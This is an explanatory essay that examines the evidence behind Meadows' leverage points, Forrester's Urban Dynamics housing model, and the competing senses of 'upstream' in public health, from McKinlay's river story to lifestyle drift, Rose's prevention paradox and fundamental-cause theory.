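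The model had 150 equations and 200 parameters, according to a history quoted in Legally Sociable's *The urban theory behind SimCity* (2019). It simulated an imaginary city over 250 years as it grew, filled its land and stagnated. Forrester then introduced policies to see whether they would revive the city. He found that low-cost housing deepened poverty when the city built it every year for 5% of the "underemployed", the poorest of the model's three classes. He also tried creating jobs, training the underemployed, and subsidising welfare and education. Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"* reports that all four programmes brought some short-term improvements but eventually made conditions worse. Forrester concluded that a city could revive itself by demolishing slum housing and putting new businesses in its place.

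Meadows endorsed the result. In the text that The Solutions Journal reprinted, she wrote that the less subsidised low-income housing a city has, the better off it is, including its low-income residents. She added that city after city had since torn such projects down. Another version, quoted in the newsletter essay *Stop Using Leverage Points*, objects only to subsidised housing "without equivalent effort at job creation". That claim is much weaker, because a city could meet the objection by creating jobs as well as building homes. The demolitions are weak evidence for the stronger claim, because a city may tear down a tower block for bad construction or neglect, which wouldn't show that its tenants would have been better off without subsidised housing.

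The example also fits poorly with Meadows' ranking. She used the rate at which a city builds subsidised homes to introduce the idea of a leverage point, but that rate is a number, and she ranked changing numbers as the weakest kind of intervention.

Other modellers soon challenged Forrester's findings. *An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City* (Rider, 1972) added the city's data on housing stock, rents, operating expenses and returns on capital to Forrester's model. In the resulting model, restricting new housing and demolishing slums drove poor people out of the city, as Forrester had found, but had little effect on the availability of jobs or on upward mobility. *Assumptions In Forrester's Urban Dynamics Model And Their Implications* (Babcock, 1972) reported a bias in the starting assumptions of Forrester's model and found that fitting the model to urban data changed its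 equilibrium.

Rider's result suggests how a city can appear to recover. Suppose 10,000 of its 100,000 workers are unemployed, and 5,000 of them leave because they can't find housing. Unemployment falls from 10% to 5.3%, although the city has added no jobs. The people who left may still be unemployed elsewhere, but a model that covers only the city doesn't count them.

In *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester's Urban Dynamics*, Jarzynka (2006), who supports housing assistance, changed some of the model's assumptions and found that its results largely held. Forrester had put all low-income housing into one stock, including homes that nobody could live in. When he tested his housing policy, the model therefore had more homes than poor households, and building more made little sense. Moving the unlivable homes into a separate stock made overcrowding appear and lowered the number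 of poor residents, but changed little else. Forrester had also assumed that a large subsidised housing programme would, just by existing, make poor people up to three times as likely to move to the city. Jarzynka thought this too high, because other cities also had such programmes and their waiting lists were long. Removing the assumption hardly altered the results.

Detroit was harder to explain with the model, in which how much businesses build depends mainly on how much land is available. Detroit had 60,000 empty lots and had built far less public housing than most cities. It had also cleared large sites for companies that never came. Jarzynka also objected to Forrester's measure of success, which was whether the city's economy escaped stagnation. Someone who cared most about minimum living standards, or about who gains and who loses, might judge the same policies differently.

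Attempts to use the model in real cities didn't settle the matter. Alfeld, who directed the urban dynamics programme at MIT in the early 1970s, describes them in *Urban dynamics—The first fifty years* (1995). He recalls that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development paid $210,000 for a two-year effort to validate the model, and that its advisers rejected essentially everything because they wanted published data behind each relationship. Meanwhile Lowell, a Massachusetts mill town with 12% unemployment, had begun to apply the theory. Its school board turned down a chance to buy, at a bargain price, an empty factory it had been using as a high school, so that industry could have the building. Six months later Wang Industries bought it and moved in 1,000 jobs. Alfeld is certain that urban dynamics helped Lowell, but concedes that nobody could separate its influence from everything else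 affecting the town.

In Concord, a prosperous town nearby, residents used similar reasoning to stop growth. They bought up building plots and limited the expansion of utilities. Between 1970 and 1990, the population rose only from 15,000 to 16,500, while the price of a three-bedroom house rose from $42,500 to over $300,000. The intervention met the residents' goal, though Alfeld remarks that only newcomers paid for it.

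One disputed model isn't enough evidence that people usually push leverage points the wrong way. But if they often do, more powerful leverage points are also more dangerous. Suppose a deep intervention will move an outcome by 10 points, and its designers have a 60% chance of choosing the right direction. The expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. A shallow intervention that moves the outcome by only 3 points, with a 95% chance of the right direction, has an expected gain of 2.7 points.

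### Levers, loops and chains

Some critics would drop the word "leverage" altogether. *Stop Using Leverage Points* argues that the lever belongs to Newtonian physics and tempts people to take a crowbar to a society. Tenants, employers and voters react to being pushed, unlike a stone under a crowbar. The strength of a social lever can also change as the system changes, while a crowbar always multiplies force by the same ratio. In the epidemic example, the elasticity rose from 0.25 to 6. Still, the epidemic equation describes a feedback loop and identifies a place where a small push has a large effect. The metaphor misleads people mainly when they expect that place to stay the same.

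The essay's other objection is that organisations can leave out feedback loops when they put the idea into practice. An international development agency hired a university to map various systems in an African country. The researchers drew diagrams with many feedback loops and picked out the most influential variables. To turn these into projects, they cut out part of the map and redrew it as a straight chain of effects leading from the chosen variable. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson thought purposeful people were always liable to do this, because someone who wants a particular result notices only the part of the loop that leads to it.

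More efficient equipment can save less energy than expected if people use it more. A boiler that needs 20% less gas to produce the same amount of heat also makes heat cheaper. If the household responds by using 10% more heat, it saves 12% of its gas instead of 20%, and if it uses 25% more, it saves nothing. Dorninger and colleagues cite this rebound effect as a reason why shallow interventions are unlikely to transform a system by themselves. However, the size of the rebound matters, because a small one cancels only part of the savings.

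Defenders of the framework reply that it was never meant to be linear. *A leverage points perspective on sustainability*, by Fischer and Riechers (2019), points out that a superficial intervention sometimes prepares the way for a deeper change, and sometimes works only after a deeper change has happened. *'Chains of leverage' as way to identify and foster transformative potential*, by Riechers, Schaal-Lagodzinski and colleagues (2025), turns this into a method. A chain of leverage is a set of elements at different depths, and at different levels of government, that reinforce one another. The analyst lists the elements at each depth and marks which dominate, which they suppress and which conflict. The analyst then identifies which elements form chains, and finally looks for places to strengthen a sustainable chain or break an unsustainable one.

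Their main example is the Jimma zone in southwestern Ethiopia, where nearly 90% of the about 3 million people live in the countryside and depend on subsistence farming. The national government wants higher production and more cash income, and has built policies and institutions around this. Long-standing local customs of sharing labour and knowledge support a different aim, secure livelihoods. Each aim has its own chain, and the government's institutions are eroding the local ones. A reformer who wanted to strengthen the local chain could look for a missing or weak link at any depth.

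This answers the complaint about straight chains reasonably well, but weakens the case for intervening at deeper points. If a shallow change can set off a deeper one, the deeper change is part of the shallow one's effect, and nobody can rank the two by depth alone. The Ethiopian example doesn't test the method either, because Riechers and colleagues judged each element's influence from their long-term knowledge of the region and did not compare the results of different interventions.

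*Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?* (Murphy, 2022) adds that leverage depends on who is acting. A policymaker can change rules much more easily than a student activist, so the activist may achieve more at a weaker leverage point that they can reach. This is another reason to treat effort separately from effect, because effort differs from person to person while Meadows' list has one order for everybody.

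### Evidence that compares the levels

Murphy also found it surprising that nobody had formally critiqued or validated Meadows' ranking in the 25 years since she published it, although other writers had cited it thousands of times. Later frameworks had rearranged her items without testing them. Much of the research still takes the order as given. *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability* (2018) describes shallow leverage points as "relatively ineffective" and a few lines later calls increases in protected land crucial. *Entry Points, Barriers, and Drivers of Transformation Toward Sustainable Organic Food Systems* (2025) examined organic food in five territories in Europe and North Africa and concluded that interventions at the four levels would differ in effectiveness. It based that conclusion partly on Abson and colleagues and on Meadows' theory, so it isn't independent support for either.

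According to *Towards a collaborative interdisciplinary systems approach to urban food system transformation* (2025), there is no standard, widely accepted way to identify leverage points by qualitative methods. Two teams studying the same city could choose different points and assign them to different depths, in which case comparing their results would show little about whether deeper points are more effective.

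*Places to intervene in a model*, a 2026 paper from the system dynamics community, gives the constraint argument some support, though only for models. It used Meadows' twelve places to classify the changes that modellers made to a model as stakeholders commented on it. The early changes were deep and determined what the model could do afterwards, while the later ones were shallow. However, a modeller can revise a model's purpose in an afternoon, without the resistance a government would face in revising the purpose of an economy.

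Azimuth's *Learning from Nature with System Dynamics* (2026) explains that modellers have a useful quantitative theory of parameters and feedback loops, and can predict how a system will respond if a loop becomes stronger or weaker. They know less about what happens when somebody adds or removes a loop, and their standard diagrams don't include rules, power, goals or paradigms. The theory is therefore better developed for the interventions that Meadows thought weakest than for those she thought most powerful.

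The case for deeper leverage points is strongest when leverage means how much of a system an intervention changes. A country that starts or stops pursuing economic growth will probably change more of its laws, prices and habits than one that adjusts a single subsidy. The case is weaker when leverage means how long a change lasts, because voters can reverse a national goal at the next election, while a rebuilt road junction stays in place. There is hardly any evidence on whether deeper interventions achieve more per unit of effort.

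A fair test would compare interventions at different depths that aimed at the same outcome in similar places, and would record what each one cost and how long it lasted. For home energy use, researchers could randomly assign towns to subsidise insulation, publish every building's consumption or adopt a binding target. Paradigms can't be assigned this way, so evidence about the deepest points on Meadows' list will probably have to come from history.

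## What "upstream" means in public health

The usual advice in public health on where to act is "upstream". The field has no ranked list like Meadows', and people who agree that they should work upstream often have different places in mind. The word had a fairly definite meaning in 1975, when John McKinlay used it to accuse companies of making people ill.

### The river story

McKinlay credited the story to a talk that Irving Zola gave in 1970 to the United Ostomy Association. A physician beside a fast river hears a drowning man cry out. The physician jumps in, pulls him to shore and gives him artificial respiration. Just as the man begins to breathe, someone else cries for help, and the physician goes back into the water. This happens so often that the physician complains of having no time to see "who the hell is upstream pushing them all in".

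The last line turns a story about overwork into an accusation that someone is pushing people into the river. If people were slipping on a muddy bank, a fence would solve the problem and nobody need be at fault. McKinlay wanted fences too, but he also wanted to restrain those who pushed people in for profit. He called them the "manufacturers of illness", meaning the individuals, interest groups and companies whose ordinary business produces disease and death as a by-product. He saw a point in rescuing people, since patients have immediate needs, but thought rescue alone would never end the drownings.

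McKinlay gave two reasons why health workers were losing to these companies. Health workers arrived late, when smoking or eating badly was already a habit. The companies also used psychology better. Their advertisements told men that smoking was masculine, parents that giving their children sweets made them good parents, and wives that serving food high in cholesterol showed love. A health worker who asked people to stop was therefore asking them to give up part of their culture as well as a product.

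McKinlay's example was the American food industry, which he valued at $161 billion. Imitating real food is usually cheaper than supplying it, and preservatives let a company buy ingredients when they are cheap, store the finished product for months and sell it when prices rise. Processing can therefore increase profits even when it removes nutrients. Bakers took fourteen nutrients out of wheat to make white flour, put some back in synthetic form and called the result "enriched". He reported that Americans ate 21–25% less dairy produce, fruit and vegetables than twenty years earlier, and 70–80% more sugary snacks and soft drinks. The average adult ate 126 pounds of sugar a year, or about 157 grams a day. The industry spent $2 billion a year on advertising, and Coca-Cola alone spent $71 million in 1971.

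These figures show that diets had changed and that companies had worked hard to sell sugar, but they don't show how much of the change the companies caused. McKinlay reasoned that companies would not spend so much on advertising unless it worked. But advertising can work by moving customers from one soft drink to another, without making anyone drink more. He relied heavily on an article in *The New York Review of Books*, and he exaggerated when he wrote that people in poor countries who ate no sugar never got heart disease or cancer. The business reasons for selling processed food are the stronger part of his case, because they don't depend on anyone wanting to harm customers.

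McKinlay also extended the metaphor to criticize health workers for blaming people who couldn't swim after someone else had pushed them in. Doctors at the time linked heart disease to the competitive, impatient "Type A" personality and urged such patients to relax. In one Sunday's *New York Times*, McKinlay found employers advertising for "aggressive self-starters" and "people with the success drive", so a patient who took the doctor's advice might have trouble finding work.

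McKinlay drew the process as three stages. The activities of companies lead to risky behaviour, which leads to disease and death. Curative medicine acted on the third stage, preventive medicine on the second, and hardly anyone on the first. He called prevention itself "largely a downstream endeavor" because most of it consisted of persuading individuals to behave differently. Many later users of the metaphor take "upstream" to mean prevention, which is almost the opposite of what he argued.

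His remedies targeted the first stage. He thought that one effective law could achieve as much as many separate health programmes, and proposed a tax that would match a company's advertising with spending on health. A cigarette company might have to pay $3 for every $1 it spent on advertisements, so a budget of $4 million would buy only $1 million of advertising. A maker of useless but fairly harmless pills might pay $1 for every $1. An independent agency would distribute the money. McKinlay didn't want companies to choose the recipients, because the American Medical Association had taken a position favourable to tobacco in 1965 and had accepted about $18 million in research money from the industry.

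He also wanted to curb lobbying but admitted that he had no specific proposal. Finally, he wanted public education to cover the companies as well as the risks. He wrote that few Americans knew their Thanksgiving turkey might come from the Greyhound Corporation and their potatoes from Boeing. He hoped that people who knew more about such companies would support limits on their influence.

### Four senses of "upstream"

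In McKinlay's version of the story, the person who pushes people into the river acts before anyone is drowning, causes the fall that leads to the drowning, and is to blame for it. McKinlay identified this person with large corporations, which also operate at a higher social level than the victims. "Upstream" can refer to any of these four properties, and they don't always occur together. Each row of the table compares two actions that differ in only one of them.

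| Sense of "upstream" | More upstream | Less upstream | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Advising a healthy 20-year-old to stop smoking | Giving a 60-year-old the same advice after a heart attack | The cause is smoking, the advice goes to one person, and no company has to act |
| Causal distance | Treating the sleep apnoea that raises a patient's blood pressure | Prescribing a tablet that lowers the blood pressure | One doctor treats one patient on the same day, and nobody is to blame |
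| Social level | Requiring millers to add folic acid to flour | Giving folic acid tablets to one woman who hopes to conceive | Both correct a shortage of the same vitamin before pregnancy, and nobody caused the shortage |
| Responsibility | Making a company that knew its lead paint was poisonous pay to remove it from a city's flats | Removing it at the taxpayers' expense | Workers strip the same paint from the same flats in the same month |

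Time and causal distance are easy to confuse because causes come before their effects. But someone can address a distal cause late in a disease, for example by finding a warmer home for a patient who has already had a heart attack. Responsibility also differs from causal distance. The person most to blame for a harm can be its proximal cause, as when a drunk driver hits a pedestrian. The driver's childhood and the local bus timetable are further back in the causal chain, but few people would hold the bus company responsible.

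Each sense has its users. McMahon (2021), in *Framing action to reduce health inequalities*, notes that Lundberg, a critic of the way researchers use the metaphor, takes the story to be about when to intervene, before people enter the water. McMahon, who trained as a physiotherapist, recalls in a doctoral thesis that clinical teachers used it in the same way, so that even lifestyle advice to one patient counted as upstream. Braveman (2011) uses causal distance, and places knowledge, attitudes and behaviour such as smoking at the downstream end because other social conditions shape them. A 2013 report from NHS Scotland, according to *Linking families with pre-school children from healthcare services to community resources*, sorted actions into downstream, midstream and upstream, with the downstream ones closest to the individual. This is the social-level sense. McKinlay's own usage depends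 most on responsibility. (The supply-chain sense, common in discussions of AI, is a fifth.)

These differences matter when people have to agree on a plan. A clinic that advises healthy teenagers not to smoke is upstream in time. It is downstream in social level, because it deals with one teenager at a time, and in responsibility, because it asks nothing of tobacco companies. Two officials could therefore disagree about whether the clinic is "upstream" even if they agree on all the facts about it.

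### What people use the word to argue for

McMahon reviewed 24 articles on health inequalities whose authors used the metaphor to argue for a particular kind of action. All of them rejected explanations that dealt only with individual behaviour. They then recommended quite different things:

- Four articles favoured regulating the environments in which people live, for example through smoke-free laws, so that better health would depend less on each person's willpower.
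- Four favoured redistribution, such as higher minimum wages and better protection against poverty.
- Two wanted to change social norms and power relations. One of them criticised HIV programmes that taught women to protect themselves, because many women had little say over whether their partners used protection.
- The remaining fourteen were mainly about ways of working. They asked health workers to learn how politics works, to let residents lead local campaigns, to think in terms of systems, or to accept a wider range of research methods.

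The categories overlap, and McMahon chose the articles as rich examples of the metaphor, so the counts don't show how common each use is across public health. They do show that the word "upstream" is imprecise by itself. Smoke-free laws and higher wages are both upstream by social level, but they act on different causes, and a government could adopt either without the other. When "upstream" describes a way of working, it is even less tied to a place in a causal chain. For example, a nurse who learns to lobby gains a way to act upstream but hasn't yet chosen what to change.

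McMahon also told the story to 18 people in the north of England who were involved in a research partnership to reduce health inequalities, and asked what it meant in that context. *Working ‘upstream’ to reduce social inequalities in health* (2021) reports that six thought of improving material and social conditions. Five thought of making health services equally accessible, for instance by dealing with language barriers or the cost of travelling to an appointment. Another five thought of early prevention. Two could not connect the story with any way of working, one of whom said that the rescuer would eventually collapse with exhaustion or give up and leave.

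The participants who thought of "upstream" as early prevention were using the word to refer to time. One of them rejected the view that lifestyle advice is downstream, because the advice comes before any illness appears. Another participant first equated "upstream" with national government, but later decided that the level at which someone acts is different from their ability to address root causes. A third thought the metaphor was backwards, because getting to the root of a problem meant starting at the bottom, with the grassroots.

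Most participants did have a wider view. Of the ten who thought first of services or early prevention, six went on to talk about larger forces such as economic inequality, but the story hadn't prompted them to. McMahon suggests that people replaced a difficult question about society with an easier one about their own jobs. The sample was small and the participants had volunteered, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, only three participants knew the academic meaning of the metaphor, even though their partnership existed to reduce health inequalities. A health department that uses the metaphor with the general public can expect at least as much confusion.

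### From "pushed" to "falling"

Van Schalkwyk and colleagues think that public health has lost the most important part of the story. Many writers now describe people as "falling" into the river, which doesn't imply that anyone pushed them. Campbell, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), for example, say in *Commonly cited approaches to reducing health inequalities* that the metaphor is about why people fall in. They also say it originally meant prevention, although McKinlay had classed most prevention as downstream.

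Their two examples of upstream action are upstream in other senses, but don't reach whoever is responsible. One is a legal minimum price for alcohol, which raises the price of the cheap drinks that the heaviest drinkers favour. It is upstream by social level because it changes prices for everyone, but it is not a tax, so the drinks industry keeps the extra money from each sale. The other is a trial in Barcelona that guaranteed poor households a minimum income. It addresses a distal cause of illness without requiring anyone to decide who made the households poor.

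Van Schalkwyk and colleagues also criticise the river metaphor itself. A river, including its depth and current, seems natural, but here it stands for hazards that people created and can change, such as working conditions, food prices and the number of shops selling alcohol. Companies help to create these hazards, partly through lobbying. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues suggest a canal instead, because people build canals. They think the natural image is especially misleading in poorer countries, where it can hide the effects of colonial rule and foreign companies.

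In McKinlay's version of the river story, the pushing happens in daylight, where any passer-by could see it, but companies often do the most harm through political work behind closed doors. The story also fits his remedies badly, because someone who sees a man pushing people into a river would try to stop him and would be unlikely to think of advertising rules or limits on lobbying.

Another problem with "pushing" is that a push is usually deliberate, whereas McKinlay defined illness as a by-product of business. A baker who removes fibre from bread to make it whiter doesn't intend to cause bowel disease. The baker may still be responsible, particularly after learning of the risk, but this is closer to negligence than to assault. Some illnesses have no pusher, so "falling" may be the better word for a child born with a faulty heart valve, but it doesn't suit a teenager who started smoking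 after seeing hundreds of cigarette advertisements.

How much the change of wording matters is uncertain. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who read about crime described as a "virus" were more likely to propose social reforms, while those who read about it as a "beast" preferred more policing and harsher sentences. "Pushed" and "falling" could plausibly also lead people to different policies, but the experiments they cite tested other metaphors. McMahon's interviews give some reason for doubt. The paper on them quotes McKinlay's version, in which people are pushed, yet the participants' main interpretations concerned living conditions, health services and early prevention rather than companies that cause harm. Restoring the original verb might therefore change less than van Schalkwyk and colleagues hope, unless the speaker also explains who is pushing and how.

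### Commercial determinants of health

Research on the "commercial determinants of health" tries to give that explanation. The term covers the ways companies' products, practices and political activity affect health. *An overview of the commercial determinants of health* (Mialon, 2020) traces the term to a 2013 commentary and divides the subject into three parts: unhealthy products, harmful practices, and global conditions, such as trade agreements, that make those practices easier.

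The distinction between products and practices extends McKinlay's argument. A company that sells bananas has a healthy product, but it can still damage health by underpaying its workers or avoiding taxes that would have paid for hospitals. Political practices include lobbying, funding friendly research and offering voluntary schemes in place of laws. Researchers know most about the tobacco industry's political practices, because lawsuits in the late 1990s gave them access to the companies' internal documents. Britain's Public Health Responsibility Deal, a partnership between government and business, is a later example. Mialon cites research that found alcohol companies had used it to shape regulation to their liking and avoid stricter rules.

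Some writers in this field borrow the language of infectious disease. The cigarette is the agent, like a virus, the smoker is the host, and the tobacco company is the vector, like the mosquito that carries malaria. By this comparison, warning people about cigarettes might not be enough, just as warning villagers about malaria doesn't remove the mosquitoes. The comparison fits less well when a company also does some good. Mialon describes assessments of a fast-food chain and a mining company which found that both provided jobs that could benefit health, but that insecure work and environmental damage could undo the benefit.

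According to van Schalkwyk and colleagues, the products of four industries (tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels) account for at least a third of preventable deaths worldwide each year. This is a strong reason to study these industries, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the deaths the companies' marketing and lobbying caused, because some people would drink alcohol or burn coal without any encouragement. Showing that a company is responsible therefore requires separate evidence, such as proof that it knew of a danger and hid it.

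Companies also have an interest in which causes other people study. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues cite the historian Robert Proctor, who describes how the tobacco industry tried to move the explanation for smoking-related disease as far downstream as possible, to individual choices or events inside cells. Research on those causes can be sound but incomplete. A study of how smoke damages lung cells, for example, leaves out the role of the company that sold the cigarettes.

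### Lifestyle drift

Government policies sometimes start by recognising the social causes of unequal health but end up concentrating on individual behaviour, for example by giving people advice. Popay, Whitehead and Hunter (2010), in *Injustice is killing people on a large scale*, named this "lifestyle drift". They added that such policies also tend to narrow their focus to the poorest people, even though health usually worsens step by step from the richest to the poorest.

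Suppose a ministry announces that bad housing and low wages cause heart disease, and asks local health departments to act. The departments have no power over wages and little money for housing, but they do have nurses and leaflets, so two years later the programme consists of cookery classes. The programme is still upstream in time, because the classes aim to prevent disease. But it has moved downstream in causal distance and social level, and it now makes residents responsible for a problem that the ministry first blamed on their wages and housing. The ministry can still truthfully call the programme "upstream" because the word can refer to timing alone, and people may not notice the change unless they ask which sense it means.

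*Lifestyle drift and the phenomenon of 'citizen shift'* (Williams and Fullagar, 2018) documented something similar in an English neighbourhood it calls Kingsland, then among the most deprived 1% of areas in the country. From 2000 to 2010, a government programme gave the neighbourhood about £50 million to improve jobs, housing, crime, education and health together. A second scheme, meant to increase sport in poor areas, ran from 2002 to 2007, and the same residents' association hosted both. Exercise became a prominent part of the regeneration. The programme put £1 million towards a leisure centre with a swimming pool, and at first local people had subsidised entry, a crèche and free activities.

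Williams spent 16 months in the neighbourhood from March 2012, after both schemes had ended, and recorded about 850 hours of observation. Many of the subsidies had shrunk or disappeared. The city's head of sport said that for every Kingsland resident who used the centre, it needed a customer from elsewhere to balance its books. Organisations that had worked together now competed, and the centre's manager threatened to "fall out" with a friend who wanted to run exercise classes in the park. Some groups introduced fees they didn't need because they thought people who paid would "take ownership". The leaflets for a women's weight-loss group listed the number of a mobile phone that was switched off in a desk drawer. Williams and Fullagar call this last stage "citizen shift", because residents who had been citizens with a right to a service became customers responsible for finding and paying for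 it.

The case is well documented but less clear-cut than the term suggests. Residents had asked for a swimming pool, so some of the emphasis on exercise came from them. The £1 million was only 2% of the grant, and Williams and Fullagar cite research finding that the national programme had a relatively positive effect on health inequalities. The observations also began after the money had run out, and advice and paid classes survived partly because they were cheap, so the observations are better evidence of what happens when funding ends than of how the original plan changed.

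Other evidence suggests that Kingsland was not unusual. Williams and Fullagar describe a Canadian study of 121 local projects meant to address the social causes of poor diet and inactivity. Only a minority did, and most taught individuals how to live more healthily. *Explaining the UK's 'high-risk' approach to type 2 diabetes prevention* identifies two administrative causes of drift in England. The government moved public health teams from national bodies into local councils, and it placed much of diabetes prevention with family doctors, who see patients one at a time.

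*Tracing the undercurrents* (Halsall, Orpana and Jan, 2025) reviewed 32 articles on lifestyle drift. Sixteen attributed drift to neoliberalism, the belief that markets should organise most of society, which makes health each person's own responsibility. Fifteen attributed it to the biomedical model, which treats illness as a physical fault in one body. These numbers show only how often each explanation was proposed, and Halsall and colleagues call for more empirical research on how drift happens. The articles also give more ordinary explanations. Elections come before social policies have had time to work, and the causes of illness are spread across several government departments, while ministers prefer problems that fit into one.

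Ten of the articles recommended giving disadvantaged groups a larger part in designing programmes, and eight recommended making health a concern of every government department. Halsall and colleagues warn that participation can itself cause drift. In their own work with the Icelandic Prevention Model, a programme that tries to change young people's surroundings, youth advocates more often supported educational campaigns and life-skills classes. Halsall and colleagues therefore recommend that participants learn the evidence on social causes before helping to choose what a programme will do.

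## Evidence for and against upstream prevention

Lifestyle drift matters only if advice and clinics achieve less than the social measures they replace. The best-known argument that they achieve less comes from the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*. Rose thought doctors often confused the question of why a particular patient fell ill with the question of why a population has so many patients. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, a study comparing lung cancer patients with their healthy neighbours would find no difference in smoking, only differences in susceptibility, and doctors would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

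Blood pressure follows a similar pattern. It varied about as much, proportionally, among middle-aged civil servants in London as among Kenyan nomads, perhaps for the same mainly genetic reasons. But the whole range was higher in London, so high blood pressure was common there and absent among the nomads. Comparing the civil servants with one another could not have explained this difference between the two populations.

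The two questions can lead to different policies. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, gives the example of children who fall ill from dirty water. A study of families within one village might show that boiling the water helps, while a comparison of villages might show that those with sick children need a clean water supply.

### The population strategy and the prevention paradox

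A high-risk strategy finds the people most likely to fall ill and treats or advises them. A population strategy lowers everyone's risk a little, for example by reducing the salt in bread. Suppose 9,000 of a town's 10,000 residents each have a 1% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, and the other 1,000 each have a 5% chance. The expected number of heart attacks is 90 in the larger group and 50 in the smaller one. A clinic that halves the risk in the high-risk group would prevent 25 heart attacks. A change in the food supply that cuts everyone's risk by a fifth would prevent 28, although it would do much less for each high-risk resident.

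The order reverses if the high-risk group is in enough danger:

| Risk in the high-risk group | Heart attacks expected in the town | Prevented by the clinic | Prevented by the food change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 140 | 25 | 28 |
| 6% | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| 10% | 190 | 50 | 38 |

The food change prevents more cases than the clinic when its percentage reduction is larger than the clinic's reduction multiplied by the high-risk group's share of all cases. In the top row that share is 36%, so the clinic prevents 18% of the town's heart attacks and the food change prevents 20%. This comparison assumes the clinic finds every high-risk resident and they all follow its treatment. It also ignores what each measure costs.

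Rose's figures came from a British heart disease project in which the 15% of men with the worst risk factors had 32% of the heart attacks over five years. Halving those men's risk would have prevented 16% of all heart attacks. To do better, a population strategy would have had to cut everyone's risk by more than 16%, which is possible but far from guaranteed. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, which compares the two strategies for smoking, also concludes that the better choice depends on the disease, the distribution of risk and the chance of achieving the intended reduction. *The High-benefit Approach* points out another weakness of high-risk strategies, which is that the people at highest risk are not always the ones who respond to treatment.

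The prevention paradox is that a measure can help a population a great deal while offering little to each person who takes part. In the invented town, the food change lowers a low-risk resident's chance of a heart attack from 1% to 0.8%, so 500 such people have to change their diet to prevent one heart attack. The clinic prevents one for every 40 patients it treats. Rose thought health education motivated people weakly because their health next year would be much the same whether or not they took the advice. The paradox may also contribute to lifestyle drift. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes an "individualising pull" on prevention, which arises because funders and politicians are drawn to the people who look most likely to benefit.

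A small harm can also easily outweigh a small benefit. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one patient in 1,000 each year. Rose therefore thought people could presume it was safe to remove an unnatural exposure, such as tobacco smoke or polluted air, but that anyone who wanted to add something new, such as a drug or a vaccine, had to produce good evidence that it was safe. *Combating Disease Mongering* complains that medicine accepted Rose's argument for treating whole populations and forgot these warnings.

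### Frieden's pyramid

Frieden (2010), in *A Framework for Public Health Action*, extended this reasoning to the whole of public health. Frieden, who then directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, arranged its measures in a pyramid:

| Tier | What it involves | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base) | Social and economic conditions | Less poverty, better education |
| 2 | Surroundings that make the healthy choice the default | Fluoridated water, smoke-free laws, tobacco taxes |
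| 3 | One-off or infrequent protection | Vaccination, colonoscopy |
| 4 | Continuing clinical care | Tablets for high blood pressure |
| 5 (top) | Advice and education | Counselling about diet |

Frieden argues that measures near the base of his health impact pyramid tend to achieve more because they reach more people and demand less effort from each. For example, the risk of heart disease and stroke starts to rise at a systolic blood pressure of about 115, well below the level at which doctors prescribed tablets, so even perfect treatment would fail to prevent almost half of the harm. Advice is even less effective. Among smokers who want to quit, a doctor's clear warning doubles the proportion who succeed, but 90% still fail.

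These examples support parts of the order, but Frieden says that the pyramid "postulates" it, and the paper has no common measure for comparing the tiers. Vaccination, in the third tier, was preventing 2.5 million child deaths a year, more deaths than most smoke-free laws or road improvements could be expected to prevent. At the base, economic growth reduces the diseases of poverty but can also bring more smoking, overeating and traffic. Frieden credits the base with the greatest "potential" but calls the second tier "generally the most effective", so on this account the measures furthest upstream do not usually work best in practice.

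Politics explains some of this difference. School lessons about smoking do little or no good but upset no one, while taxes on soft drinks provoke opposition. Frieden advised health departments to work at every tier, partly because work at one tier can make work at another more effective. Advice to use condoms, for instance, works better where people can easily get them.

### Fundamental causes

The strongest argument for acting on the base of the pyramid comes from Link and Phelan's *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease* (1995). Poor Americans remained sicker than rich ones even after sanitation and vaccines had dealt with most of the earlier causes of this gap. The sociologist Charles Kadushin had concluded in 1964 that the lower classes were no longer more likely to develop disease, but later research found that the gap had persisted and, for some outcomes, grown. Smoking,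 diet and exercise had replaced poor sanitation and infections such as measles as the links between poverty and illness. Before the 1960s there was no evidence that poorer Americans smoked more. The difference appeared as people learned that smoking was dangerous and better-off people quit.

Link and Phelan called social position a "fundamental cause" because it gives people money, knowledge, power, prestige and helpful friends, which they can use against almost any disease. When one route from poverty to illness closes, others open, and people with more of these resources avoid the new danger sooner. For example, poor people were already more likely to inject drugs before 1980, and the arrival of HIV made the habit much deadlier. The theory applies only while new diseases, risks, knowledge or treatments keep arriving. Without them, closing each route would steadily shrink the health gap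 between rich and poor.

If the theory is right, social position should matter more for preventable deaths, such as those from lung cancer, than for deaths from brain cancer. *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks* (Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy, 2024) reports that several studies have found this pattern. Evidence from Scotland, where health care is available to everyone, fits the theory less well. *Socio-economic inequalities in rates of amenable mortality in Scotland* found that inequality in deaths that good health care should prevent was about as large as inequality in all deaths. Universal care had clearly not removed the gap, but the theory predicts a larger gap in treatable deaths than in all deaths, and overall the difference between the two was not significant.

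Schmitz and colleagues also ran a new test using the records of 2,421 German monks born between 1840 and 1959. "Padres" had degrees in theology and often ran the monastery, while "brothers" worked as cooks, gardeners or gatekeepers. Both groups had the same housing, similar food and equal access to doctors. If resources are what protect people, the monks' status should not have affected their survival. The researchers found no significant difference in survival between the two groups in any generation.

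The smallest group had only 58 men, so the gap of 6.5 years in their average age at death could have been due to chance. The largest group is more convincing. Among its 890 monks, born between 1900 and 1919, the brothers died at 75.1 on average and the padres at 74.1. However, monasteries screened applicants for illness and standardised daily habits and friendships as well as material conditions. The result is therefore equally consistent with the view that the gap outside monasteries comes mostly from smoking or dangerous jobs. Countries with more economic inequality also don't always have wider gaps in mortality, which is evidence against the theory.

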